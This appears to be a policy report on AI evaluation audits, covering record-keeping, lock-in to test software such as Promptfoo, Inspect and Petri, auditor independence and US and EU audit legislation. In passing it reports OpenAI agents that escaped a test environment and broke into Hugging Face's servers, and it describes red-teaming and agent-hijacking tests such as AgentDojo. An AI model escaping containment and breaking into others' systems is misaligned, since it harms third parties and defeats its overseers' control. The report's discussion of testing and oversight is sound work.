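Once a developer withdraws a model, other people can check a study of it only from the study's records. Because the 293 raw outputs from Sarkar's study survive, other researchers can still repeat several of its analyses, including the comparison of the models' answers with the correct ones. With only summary tables, Sarkar wrote, "half this paper would be unfalsifiable". The records must also include the rules of the analysis. Sarkar compared two reasonable rules for combining repeated measurements, and they gave different results for four of the eight models. The choice of rule changed the study's headline figure by 7 percentage points.

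The recommendations in Sarkar, *Transect*, *CARE-MH* and Anthropic's account overlap. Together with the problems described above, they suggest that an auditor should keep:

- the full transcript of every attempt, including crashes and attempts that the scorer never graded
- the exact version name of the model, the company that hosted it, and the date and time of each run
- the temperature and other model settings, the instructions, the tools, and the limits on time, text and attempts
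- the test items, and the exact versions of the harness, the scorer and the packages they need
- the sandbox's operating system, and both its guaranteed and its maximum memory and processing power
- the judge model's version, instructions and raw responses, with a note of any that came from a cache
- the rules for excluding attempts and combining runs

Default settings may not save all of this, as with Inspect's raw requests and responses.

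For an open-weight model, the auditor can also archive the weights, as Wolfrath and colleagues recommend for work that must stay reproducible for years. Another party can then re-run the audit later, though someone still has to pay for the hardware.

Records of a closed model can't show how it would have answered questions nobody asked, or prove that the auditor kept every transcript. A second auditor could guard against selective reporting by re-running a random sample of the tasks while the model is still available. The first auditor could also publish a hash of the full set of transcripts on the day of the test, so that others could detect any later changes.

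## Vendor lock-in and who owns the test software

Vendor lock-in means that leaving a product is so difficult or expensive that users stay regardless of its merits. Anyone who depends on one supplier's product risks losing access to it, because the supplier can raise the price, drop the product or sell the company. Stored transcripts are much less useful if the auditor can no longer run or afford the software that reads them.

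Besides licence fees, an organisation can be locked in to a product by its staff's knowledge of it, old code that runs only on it, files in its format, and reviewers who expect results in a familiar form. The drug and medical device industries have faced all of these with SAS.

### Why companies found it hard to leave SAS

*Industry Considerations in Diversifying the Statistical Tool Sets* (Lystig, 2021) describes an attempt to move from SAS to R at Medtronic, a medical device company where Lystig led biostatistics. The main motive was cost. Medtronic's SAS fee rose in proportion to the number of desktop computers with the program, so each person who switched would save the company money. Lystig also thought relying on one product put the company in a poor negotiating position.

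Later contracts replaced the per-computer fee with a flat fee for any use of SAS, up to a certain number of users. Suppose 500 people use SAS at $1,000 each. Under the old terms, moving 100 of them to R saves $100,000 a year. Under a flat fee of $500,000 for up to 500 users, moving them saves nothing until the contract ends, while the cost of retraining them starts at once. Support at Medtronic for moving to R fell. The flat fee discouraged the move, though that may not have been its purpose, since many customers like a predictable bill.

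Experienced programmers and statisticians also resisted. The company pushed new employees to use R and let long-serving ones wait. But SAS worked well for some tasks, such as handling data from devices, and had no competitive replacement for them, so new employees who took on those tasks ended up using SAS too. Fears about regulatory compliance were not a major hurdle. Lystig called the larger problem "institutional inertia".

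Medtronic is only one example, but Johnson & Johnson also kept SAS for building its data sets because its staff had long used it. Even a company whose staff have all stopped using SAS may still need it, because FDA reviewers may ask for a SAS version of an R analysis, as they increasingly did in 2026. If the company has cancelled its licence, it must then buy another or pay a contractor.

### A file format from the 1980s

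Drug companies normally send the FDA their data sets in a format called XPT, which was originally a way to move data between SAS programs on different operating systems. Its specification is open, so other programs can read and write XPT files, and nobody needs a SAS licence to make them. The R Consortium's third pilot, for example, produced them in R.

XPT still ties every submission to the limits of 1980s software. Straub, Parmar and Masel, in *Breaking Free from the XPT*, list several:

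- A variable's name can have at most 8 characters, and its descriptive label at most 40.
- A text entry can have at most 200 characters, so a company must split a longer description of a side effect.
- Text can contain only basic English characters, which rules out Japanese and even the "ü" in an investigator's name.
- The format pads short entries with blanks, which can waste up to 70% of a file's space.

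The FDA looked for a replacement in 2022 and chose JSON, a plain-text format that almost any programming language can read. CDISC, which sets standards for trial data, released Dataset-JSON in August 2023 and later revised it. In April 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on the new format.

Pilot 5 replaced every XPT file in a small submission with Dataset-JSON. The team sent it to the FDA in autumn 2025 with R scripts that converted the new files into R's own format and analysed the copies. Companies often work this way, but according to the R Consortium's minutes from December 2025, FDA reviewers treat the submitted XPT files as the "source of truth" and write their programs to read them directly, so the copies gave them one more thing to verify. The team removed the conversion and resubmitted in January 2026. That spring, Straub and colleagues were still waiting for the FDA to confirm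 a successful review.

The pilot also relied on the old format, XPT. The team converted its data back to XPT for the format checks, and because it had no raw patient data, it made the new tabulation files by converting existing XPT ones. Conversion can't restore a name or description that someone had already shortened to fit XPT.

An open specification therefore frees users from depending on the seller, but they can still be locked into the design. AI evaluators are now adopting shared formats. The EvalEval Coalition, which has about 400 members, has built a common format for evaluation results, and the US government's CAISI has adopted it, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). A common format makes results from different harnesses easier to compare. But once regulators and auditors have built tools around it, they may find it as hard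 to replace as XPT, so its designers should plan early for how it will change.

### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

Promptfoo is an open-source tool that attacks a company's AI application to find its weaknesses. For example, it might pose as a customer and try to make a support chatbot reveal someone else's records. Ian Webster wrote it in his spare time while leading a team at the chat service Discord, and founded a company around it with Michael D'Angelo in 2024.

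On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions. It planned to build the company's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, 130,000 of them were active each month, and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. Promptfoo had 23 employees.

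Promptfoo's founders promised to keep the tool open source and continue supporting models from many providers. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reported that OpenAI also pledged to keep the current licence, and called that commitment "the line to watch". It also reported, citing Promptfoo's website, that teams at Anthropic and Google used the tool. Those teams now had to consider whether to rely on a competitor's software.

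OpenAI could keep the licence and still favour its own models. It could be slow to support a new setting on a rival's model, which would then do worse in the tests, or it could choose default attacks that its own models already resist. Outsiders can check the published code for both problems, and customers who use several companies' models would have reason to leave if they found either. Outsiders would find it harder to notice if the team decided not to write a test that OpenAI's models would fail. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done any of this.

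OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo has little direct effect on outside audits of frontier models, because businesses mostly use the tool to test their own applications. But an auditor who used Promptfoo to judge OpenAI would be relying on OpenAI for the tool, its updates and its default tests.

Three months after the announcement, OpenAI (2026) published *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*, a guide for users of an evaluation product it was closing. Evals kept tests and results on OpenAI's own platform. The guide has users rebuild each test by hand:

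1. Copy the prompts, test cases and grading rules into a Promptfoo configuration file.
2. Run the test again, since the new run is separate from any earlier results in Evals.
3. Compare the rebuilt test with the old one before relying on it.

Text-similarity scores in the new product may not match the old ones, and OpenAI advises users to validate any rebuilt judge model. If each test took half a day, a company with 50 tests would need 25 working days to switch. That is a switching cost, even though the seller recommends the new product and is buying its maker.

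Moving to Promptfoo should make it easier for users to switch tools again, because Promptfoo keeps the test definitions in a file that they can store with their own code and run on their own computers. The purchase put an open tool under a developer's control, but it also gave users of a hosted product a more portable alternative.

### Anthropic gives Petri away

In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of Petri, its automated audit tool, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported the transfer on 8 May, alongside the release of Petri 3.0. Anthropic wrote that the move would help ensure that Petri "remains independent of any AI lab", so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. The word "remains" overstates Petri's earlier independence, since Anthropic had developed the tool itself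 until then. The company compared the transfer to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, to the Linux Foundation.

The UK AI Security Institute uses Petri as a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, so the credibility of the results matters beyond Anthropic. If Anthropic still controlled the tool, a good result for Claude would invite suspicion that Anthropic had designed the test to suit its own model.

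Petri still has ties to Anthropic. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme created it, Anthropic has used it to assess its own models, and the new version incorporates Anthropic's Bloom. Petri's original scenarios and scoring rules reflect its makers' judgements, such as the view that current models generally shouldn't report suspected wrongdoing to outsiders. Those judgements remain until a new owner changes them. The announcement doesn't say who will pay for Petri's upkeep.

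Even so, the transfer is an improvement. If a proposed change made Claude look worse, Meridian could accept it on its merits, whereas Anthropic would have had a conflict of interest. OpenAI will have that conflict whenever someone proposes a Promptfoo test that its models fail.

### From a government project to a shared one

Inspect, the harness that Petri runs on, began at the UK institute, a government body, where JJ Allaire led its development as a staff engineer. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, described the work as a sabbatical project and listed Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Inspect's users. Allaire had earlier founded RStudio, now called Posit, one of the main suppliers of R tools to drug companies.

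Allaire co-founded Meridian in 2025 and is a visiting researcher at CAISI, according to the online biography *Joseph J. Allaire*. The UK AI Security Institute's documentation now names the institute and Meridian as joint developers of Inspect, but the code is still in the British government's public repository.

Joint development gives Inspect some protection if either organisation withdraws. Founders Pledge warned in 2026 that political support for maintaining the UK institute had weakened. The charity has a stake in that argument, because it had just given $100,000 to a think tank that campaigns to protect the institute. Even so, either organisation could lose funding, through a government budget cut or the loss of a nonprofit's donors.

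Several audit tools also now depend on Meridian, which develops Petri and a transcript-analysis tool called Scout and shares the work on Inspect. METR called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations in a comment that UK AISI published. If Meridian ran short of money or lost a few key engineers, several auditors could have trouble at the same time.

In Posit's *Data science hangout*, Allaire said he turned to open source after seeing that the fate of proprietary products depended on the company that owned them, or on whoever acquired that company. He also said that many organisations fail to last because they don't plan for new leaders to take over.

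### What an open licence secures

Petri has the same MIT licence as Inspect, according to The Rundown AI. Anyone may therefore release a changed version of either tool, which programmers call forking. The owner of either tool can close future versions but can't take back copies people already have.

If OpenAI closed future versions of Promptfoo, users could fork the last open one, but someone would have to maintain it by adding support for new models, writing new attacks and fixing security flaws. Five engineers at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year. Promptfoo has had more than 248 contributors, so volunteers might do some of that work, though many people who contribute a small fix would not take on years of maintenance.

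Grants often don't solve the problem either. *the software stewardship lab* (2026), an essay on open-source upkeep, points out that grants usually fund a project for a fixed term, while the server bills continue. Its author had watched many good projects wind down when a grant ended or a sponsor's priorities changed.

Who controls releases matters even when the code is open. tau2-bench's licence let a volunteer fix its rescoring fault in a private copy, but everyone who downloaded the official version still got the fault.

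Whoever controls releases could also spread harmful code, deliberately or after a break-in. In December 2025, FDA staff told the R Consortium's working group that malicious packages in public archives had raised concerns about using those archives on the agency's network. Auditors can reduce this risk by staying on a fixed version and testing each update before adopting it.

Control of R is separate from its funding. The R Foundation oversees R's development. The R Consortium funds shared projects with its member companies' money but doesn't own R, and Posit has no formal connection to the foundation. A drug company that stopped paying the consortium could slow the work on validation, but it could not stop the next release of R. R's licence, which is stricter than the MIT licence, requires anyone who distributes a changed version of R to share its code on the same terms, so a buyer couldn't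 turn R into a closed product.

This separation has limits. Many analysts depend on the tidyverse packages, which Posit's staff largely maintain, so a change of strategy at Posit would affect those analysts whatever the foundation did.

AI evaluation has no close equivalent of this division. Meridian both develops the tools and has to find the money for them. A consortium of auditors, governments and AI developers could pay for maintenance while a separate body decided what went into each release, so that AI developers could contribute money without choosing the tests.

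### When everyone uses the same harness

Apollo Research weighed these risks when it replaced its own harness with Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that a shared harness would avoid duplicated work and make tests easier to exchange, since Apollo had found it painful to rewrite them for its partners' software. But Apollo would have less control over the design, wait longer for new features, and perhaps spend weeks moving old tests and fixing the resulting bugs. It switched partly because it trusted Allaire's team to maintain Inspect "for at least a few years". Allaire has since co-founded Meridian, and the open licence made it simple to continue the work there.

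Auditors have strong reasons to share test software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reported that its standard harness cut evaluation time from weeks to hours and eliminated common implementation bugs. If ten auditors each write their own harness, they may all make the same mistake, and each would have to fix it separately.

But a shared harness can give ten auditors the same wrong answer. In October 2026 the group behind HAL published a survey of agent evaluation, which Liu summarises. The group warned that a widely adopted framework gives its default metrics a lot of influence, and recommended version control for every component of a benchmark. It also cited HAL's standard cost reporting as an example of useful shared infrastructure, though Liu found doubled figures in HAL's cost column.

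Defaults influence results because many users never change them, as happened with riskmetric's demonstration scores. If two auditors both keep Inspect's default judge, which has the model grade itself, their scores might agree closely and both be too generous.

A choice between reasonable metrics can change a ranking. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) recalculated results from AgentDojo, a test of whether attackers can hijack an AI agent. Under the published method, attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.0 20.8% of the time and against GPT-4o-mini 27.2% of the time, so Gemini looked safer. Another documented method, which also considers whether the agent did its ordinary job, gave 32.0% for Gemini and 19.7% for GPT-4o-mini, reversing their order. Claude 3.5 came first under both. Qin and Tong considered the second method open to dispute, but the underlying attack results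 were the same. If a popular harness offered only one of these methods, most readers would see only one ranking.

Sharing a harness doesn't ensure that others can check old results either. Qin and Tong tried to reconstruct a published claim for each of 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, the public collection of tests for Inspect, and succeeded for only 14. The code was often available, but the models' original answers, the judge's decisions or the link between the claim and its evidence was missing.

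Inspect has open competitors. *EvalSense* (2026) lists lm-evaluation-harness, OpenCompass and LightEval, and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes another shared system for testing agents. But tools with different names may share a fault. EvalSense, Petri and METR's evaluation platform all run on Inspect, so agreement between them is weak evidence that Inspect's own code is correct.

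Most auditors should probably still use a shared harness, because the savings are large and more people are looking for its faults. For a finding that could delay a model's release, they could have someone write a separate scorer and run it on the stored transcripts, much as Roche's programmers checked their R data sets with SAS. This costs far less than maintaining a second harness. A separate scorer can't reveal a fault in how the harness ran the model, such as a missing setting, so they should also run a few dozen of the tasks on software that doesn't depend on Inspect.

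## What makes an AI auditor independent

A second scorer can catch a fault in a shared harness, but it doesn't help if the auditor has a reason to avoid an unwelcome result. It also matters whether the tool's owner and its validator are independent.

The auditor and the tool's owner need to be independent of the AI developer whose model is being tested. Whoever validates the tool should also be independent of its maker. When the UK AI Security Institute tests a company's model with Inspect, no AI developer employs the auditor or owns the tool, but the institute can't also be Inspect's independent validator because it made the tool.

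### How a developer can influence its auditor

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a different one next year. Tying the fee to the result would be the most obvious abuse, but a flat fee also puts pressure on the auditor. If a small audit firm earns $2 million of its $5 million annual income from one developer, it risks losing 40% of its income whenever it reports unfavorable findings.

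*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and requiring people who move between an AI company and an auditor to wait out a cooling-off period. It also proposes standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

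The developer usually controls access too. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers share non-public information, they typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. An auditor who gets a new model three days before release may have time to run each test only once, and no time to read the transcripts.

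A developer that controls which audits are published can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and any competent auditor has a 30% chance of missing it. A developer that commissions one audit has a 30% chance of getting a clean report. If it commissions four separate audits and may keep any of them private, the chance of at least one clean report is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. A public register that lists each audit before it starts would make unfavorable results much harder to hide.

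After an unwelcome finding, the developer can fix the problem, dispute the finding, delay the report or decline to work with the auditor again. The auditor usually can't do much in return, and depends on the developer's staff to explain what happened.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what employees may tell an outside evaluator. It grew out of an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, which investigated and released a detailed report in late August.

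OpenAI then fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported on the dispute on 9 October in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), published by ABC News. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR and gave him no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

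OpenAI disputes this account. It said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. If Korbak's account is accurate, other employees have a reason to tell evaluators less. OpenAI may instead have enforced a legitimate confidentiality rule, but then at least one person whose job included talking to METR understood the rule differently than the company did. An audit contract could reduce the risk in either case by listing what staff may share and protecting anyone who shares only what is listed.

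### A free auditor with the developer's tool, or a paid one with a neutral tool

Suppose a charity funded by donations audits one of OpenAI's models with Promptfoo, the open-source tool whose maker OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026. The charity can publish whatever it finds. The main danger is that Promptfoo's default attacks may miss the model's weaknesses, by accident or by design. But the charity can read the code, write its own attacks and score the transcripts with a separate tool.

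Now suppose OpenAI hires a contractor that uses Inspect. OpenAI doesn't control the tool, so the calculations may well be right. But the contractor still decides how many attempts the model gets and how to count them. Even if the software works perfectly, a contractor hoping for more work could report only the average success rate on a test of hacking ability, although an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. OpenAI might also have the right to keep the report private.

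The contractor's audit is weaker than the charity's if the developer's tool is open. A determined auditor can find evidence of bias in the tool's code and transcripts, but outsiders may never learn that a private report exists. If the tool were closed and ran on the developer's servers, the charity would have little advantage, because it could not check the scores and the developer could watch the tests.

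### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't replace audits. Some details of a company's safety and security are legitimately confidential, and others mean little without an expert to interpret them. Published reports also rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

They therefore want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

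- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** goes further in both directions, with fewer assumptions taken on trust and a fuller view of the company's systems and processes.
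- **AAL-4** requires enough access to rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the findings.

An auditor's access could include the model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. How much of this an auditor needs depends on the level and scope of the audit.

A developer may claim that the model an auditor tested is the same one its customers use. At AAL-1, the auditor might have to accept the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the claim with internal release records and question the engineers. At AAL-4, the auditor would need evidence that would be reliable even if the company had falsified its records.

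Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Since a model can change within days, they also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

The assurance levels describe how much an auditor can see, not whether the test software works. An auditor with access to every record in the company could still use a scorer that never runs on half the attempts, like HAL's. Brundage and colleagues do recommend making audit procedures transparent and reproducible where feasible, and letting auditors choose their own measures rather than only checking the company's. An audit report should give both the assurance level and the evidence that the test software works.

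### What developers and outside evaluators want

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, described its members' practices in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it. Internal teams know their systems deeply, and outsiders bring different methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh view.

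Outside assessors can confirm a developer's results, test the same claims with other methods, or add expertise the developer lacks. To confirm results, they might repeat the tests whose scores were surprising or close to a danger threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating tests often reveals errors in the original software or hidden bias in the scoring. It also warns that reviewing a test's design without running it cannot catch faults that appear only in operation. HAL's unscored episodes were one such fault.

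According to the forum, developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how much to involve them. That is reasonable when a company wants advice, but it gives the company too much control when the public relies on the outsiders' findings.

Outside evaluators have argued for more access and firmer rules. Staff of the evaluation organisations METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, though the paper does not state their employers' official positions. Evaluators would gain work and influence from its recommendations, just as developers gain from the forum's preference for flexibility. The UK institute was more cautious in 2024, when it thought the science was not yet developed enough to certify systems as safe.

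Developers know their systems best, and an auditor who never talks to them will make avoidable mistakes. That is a good reason to give auditors access to staff and let the company correct factual errors before publication, as Brundage and colleagues also recommend. It is a weaker reason to let the company judge itself, because developers can miss problems in their own work. HAL's team missed the errors in its own leaderboard, and Anthropic's first search for break-ins was incomplete.

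### What the FDA can do that AI evaluators can't

The FDA is independent of drug companies even though they pay it a fee for most new applications and choose and validate their own statistical software. This is because the fees are set under federal law, and a company that dislikes its reviewers can't take the application to a rival American agency. The FDA also receives the trial data, employs its own statisticians and can refuse approval.

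| | Gets the evidence | Has its own experts | Can stop the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Receives the trial data and analysis programs | Yes | Yes, before it goes on sale |
| European Commission's AI Office | Can request access to a model, including its source code | Yes, and it can appoint outside ones | The Commission can request a restriction or withdrawal, and can fine a company that refuses |
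| UK AI Security Institute | Gets what the developer agrees to share | Yes | No |
| METR and other private evaluators | Get what the developer agrees to share | Yes | No |

Of the three, AI evaluators generally have only expertise. The European Commission's powers come closest to the FDA's. The EU's AI Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model in Europe.

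A company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, so delays hurt the company. If an FDA reviewer can't run the company's R programs and asks for a SAS version, the company has a strong incentive to supply one. An AI auditor who can't run a developer's software can say so in the report, but the developer can still release the model.

The FDA mostly judges data from trials that the sponsor designed and ran, and it can't repeat them. An AI auditor with access to the model has an advantage here, because it can write its own tests and produce new evidence in a few days.

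### What the law requires of evaluators and their tools

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. The code does not require open-source tools.

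US state laws have mostly relied on developers' own reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes California's and New York's laws as generally requiring developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

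The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028. They apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) explains. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Under an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer would choose and pay the auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would get the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer could require an on-site review and forbid copying.

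Under that text, the audit checks whether the developer complies with its published safety framework and the law's other disclosure duties. An auditor could run no tests and still confirm that the company ran the ones it had promised. The audit report must describe the methods used, but the bill's audit provisions set no standard for test software. The developer publishes the report and may redact trade secrets and security details.

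A Massachusetts Senate proposal would go further by requiring big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

No federal law yet requires such audits. The main proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three sponsors from each party introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It was still pending in October and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the plan for independent reviews.

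The bill has an annual compliance audit much like Illinois's. It adds a stricter requirement for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. Several of the rules address the pressures on auditors:

- **Access:** the developer must provide unredacted records, systems and staff on request, and the evaluator must report any material limits.
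- **Reporting:** the evaluator submits a report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold it back.
- **Repetition:** the government can order another assessment to reproduce or validate the findings.
- **Danger:** an evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

Under the bill, an evaluator seeking a licence would have to submit a plan listing the benchmarks, technologies and methods it intends to use, and officials would have to find every part of the plan adequate. This comes close to an independent check of the tools, though officials could meet the requirement by reading the plan without testing any software. The bill doesn't require the software to be open source or to be tested on cases with known answers, but officials could write more detailed rules later.

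Under the bill, an evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives evaluators a reason to report problems even when the client would rather they didn't. But the bill also shields them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which removes another reason to be careful.

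The evaluator could not itself block a model, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend one after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer challenged the order at a hearing, the government would have to justify it, so the burden of proof would remain the opposite of the FDA's. The bill would also override state audit rules, including those in Illinois.

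Anthropic's own draft bill is more lenient. Politico published it on 16 October, after the company had shared it with congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developer if the amount did not depend on the result. They too would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but they would need no licence and could certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the evaluator's findings.

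Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects auditors under such a system to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. That seems likely, since the audited company is the customer and nobody checks the auditor's methods.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft a translation of the company's policy ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). It is not a bill before Congress. Cimino has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws and, Hashim reports, suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

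The government could also do the testing itself. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a Department of Energy programme that would require developers to submit their most powerful models for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department's role would be closer to the FDA's than a hired private auditor's is, but the proposal has not become law.

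### Would strict rules leave enough auditors?

The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. Many people with the right skills have worked for AI developers, so strict independence rules could exclude them. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to show that they are independent of the AI industry as a whole, and would hold their subcontractors to the same conflict-of-interest rules.

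The number of eligible auditors depends heavily on how officials define a conflict of interest. Suppose 100 people can judge whether a model gives dangerous help with viruses, and 60 of them have recently worked for one of four developers, 15 at each. Banning everyone with recent industry ties leaves 40 people, while banning people only from judging a former employer leaves 85 for any one audit. Under the narrower ban, an auditor might still want to harm a former employer's rival or hope for a job at the company under audit, but disclosure and cooling-off periods can reduce those risks.

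The people who choose an audit's tests and sign its report should meet the strictest independence rules, because they have the most freedom to favour the developer. A virologist who grades answers has less freedom to do so and needs less independence, especially if the harness hides which company's model wrote each answer and mixes in answers from other models.
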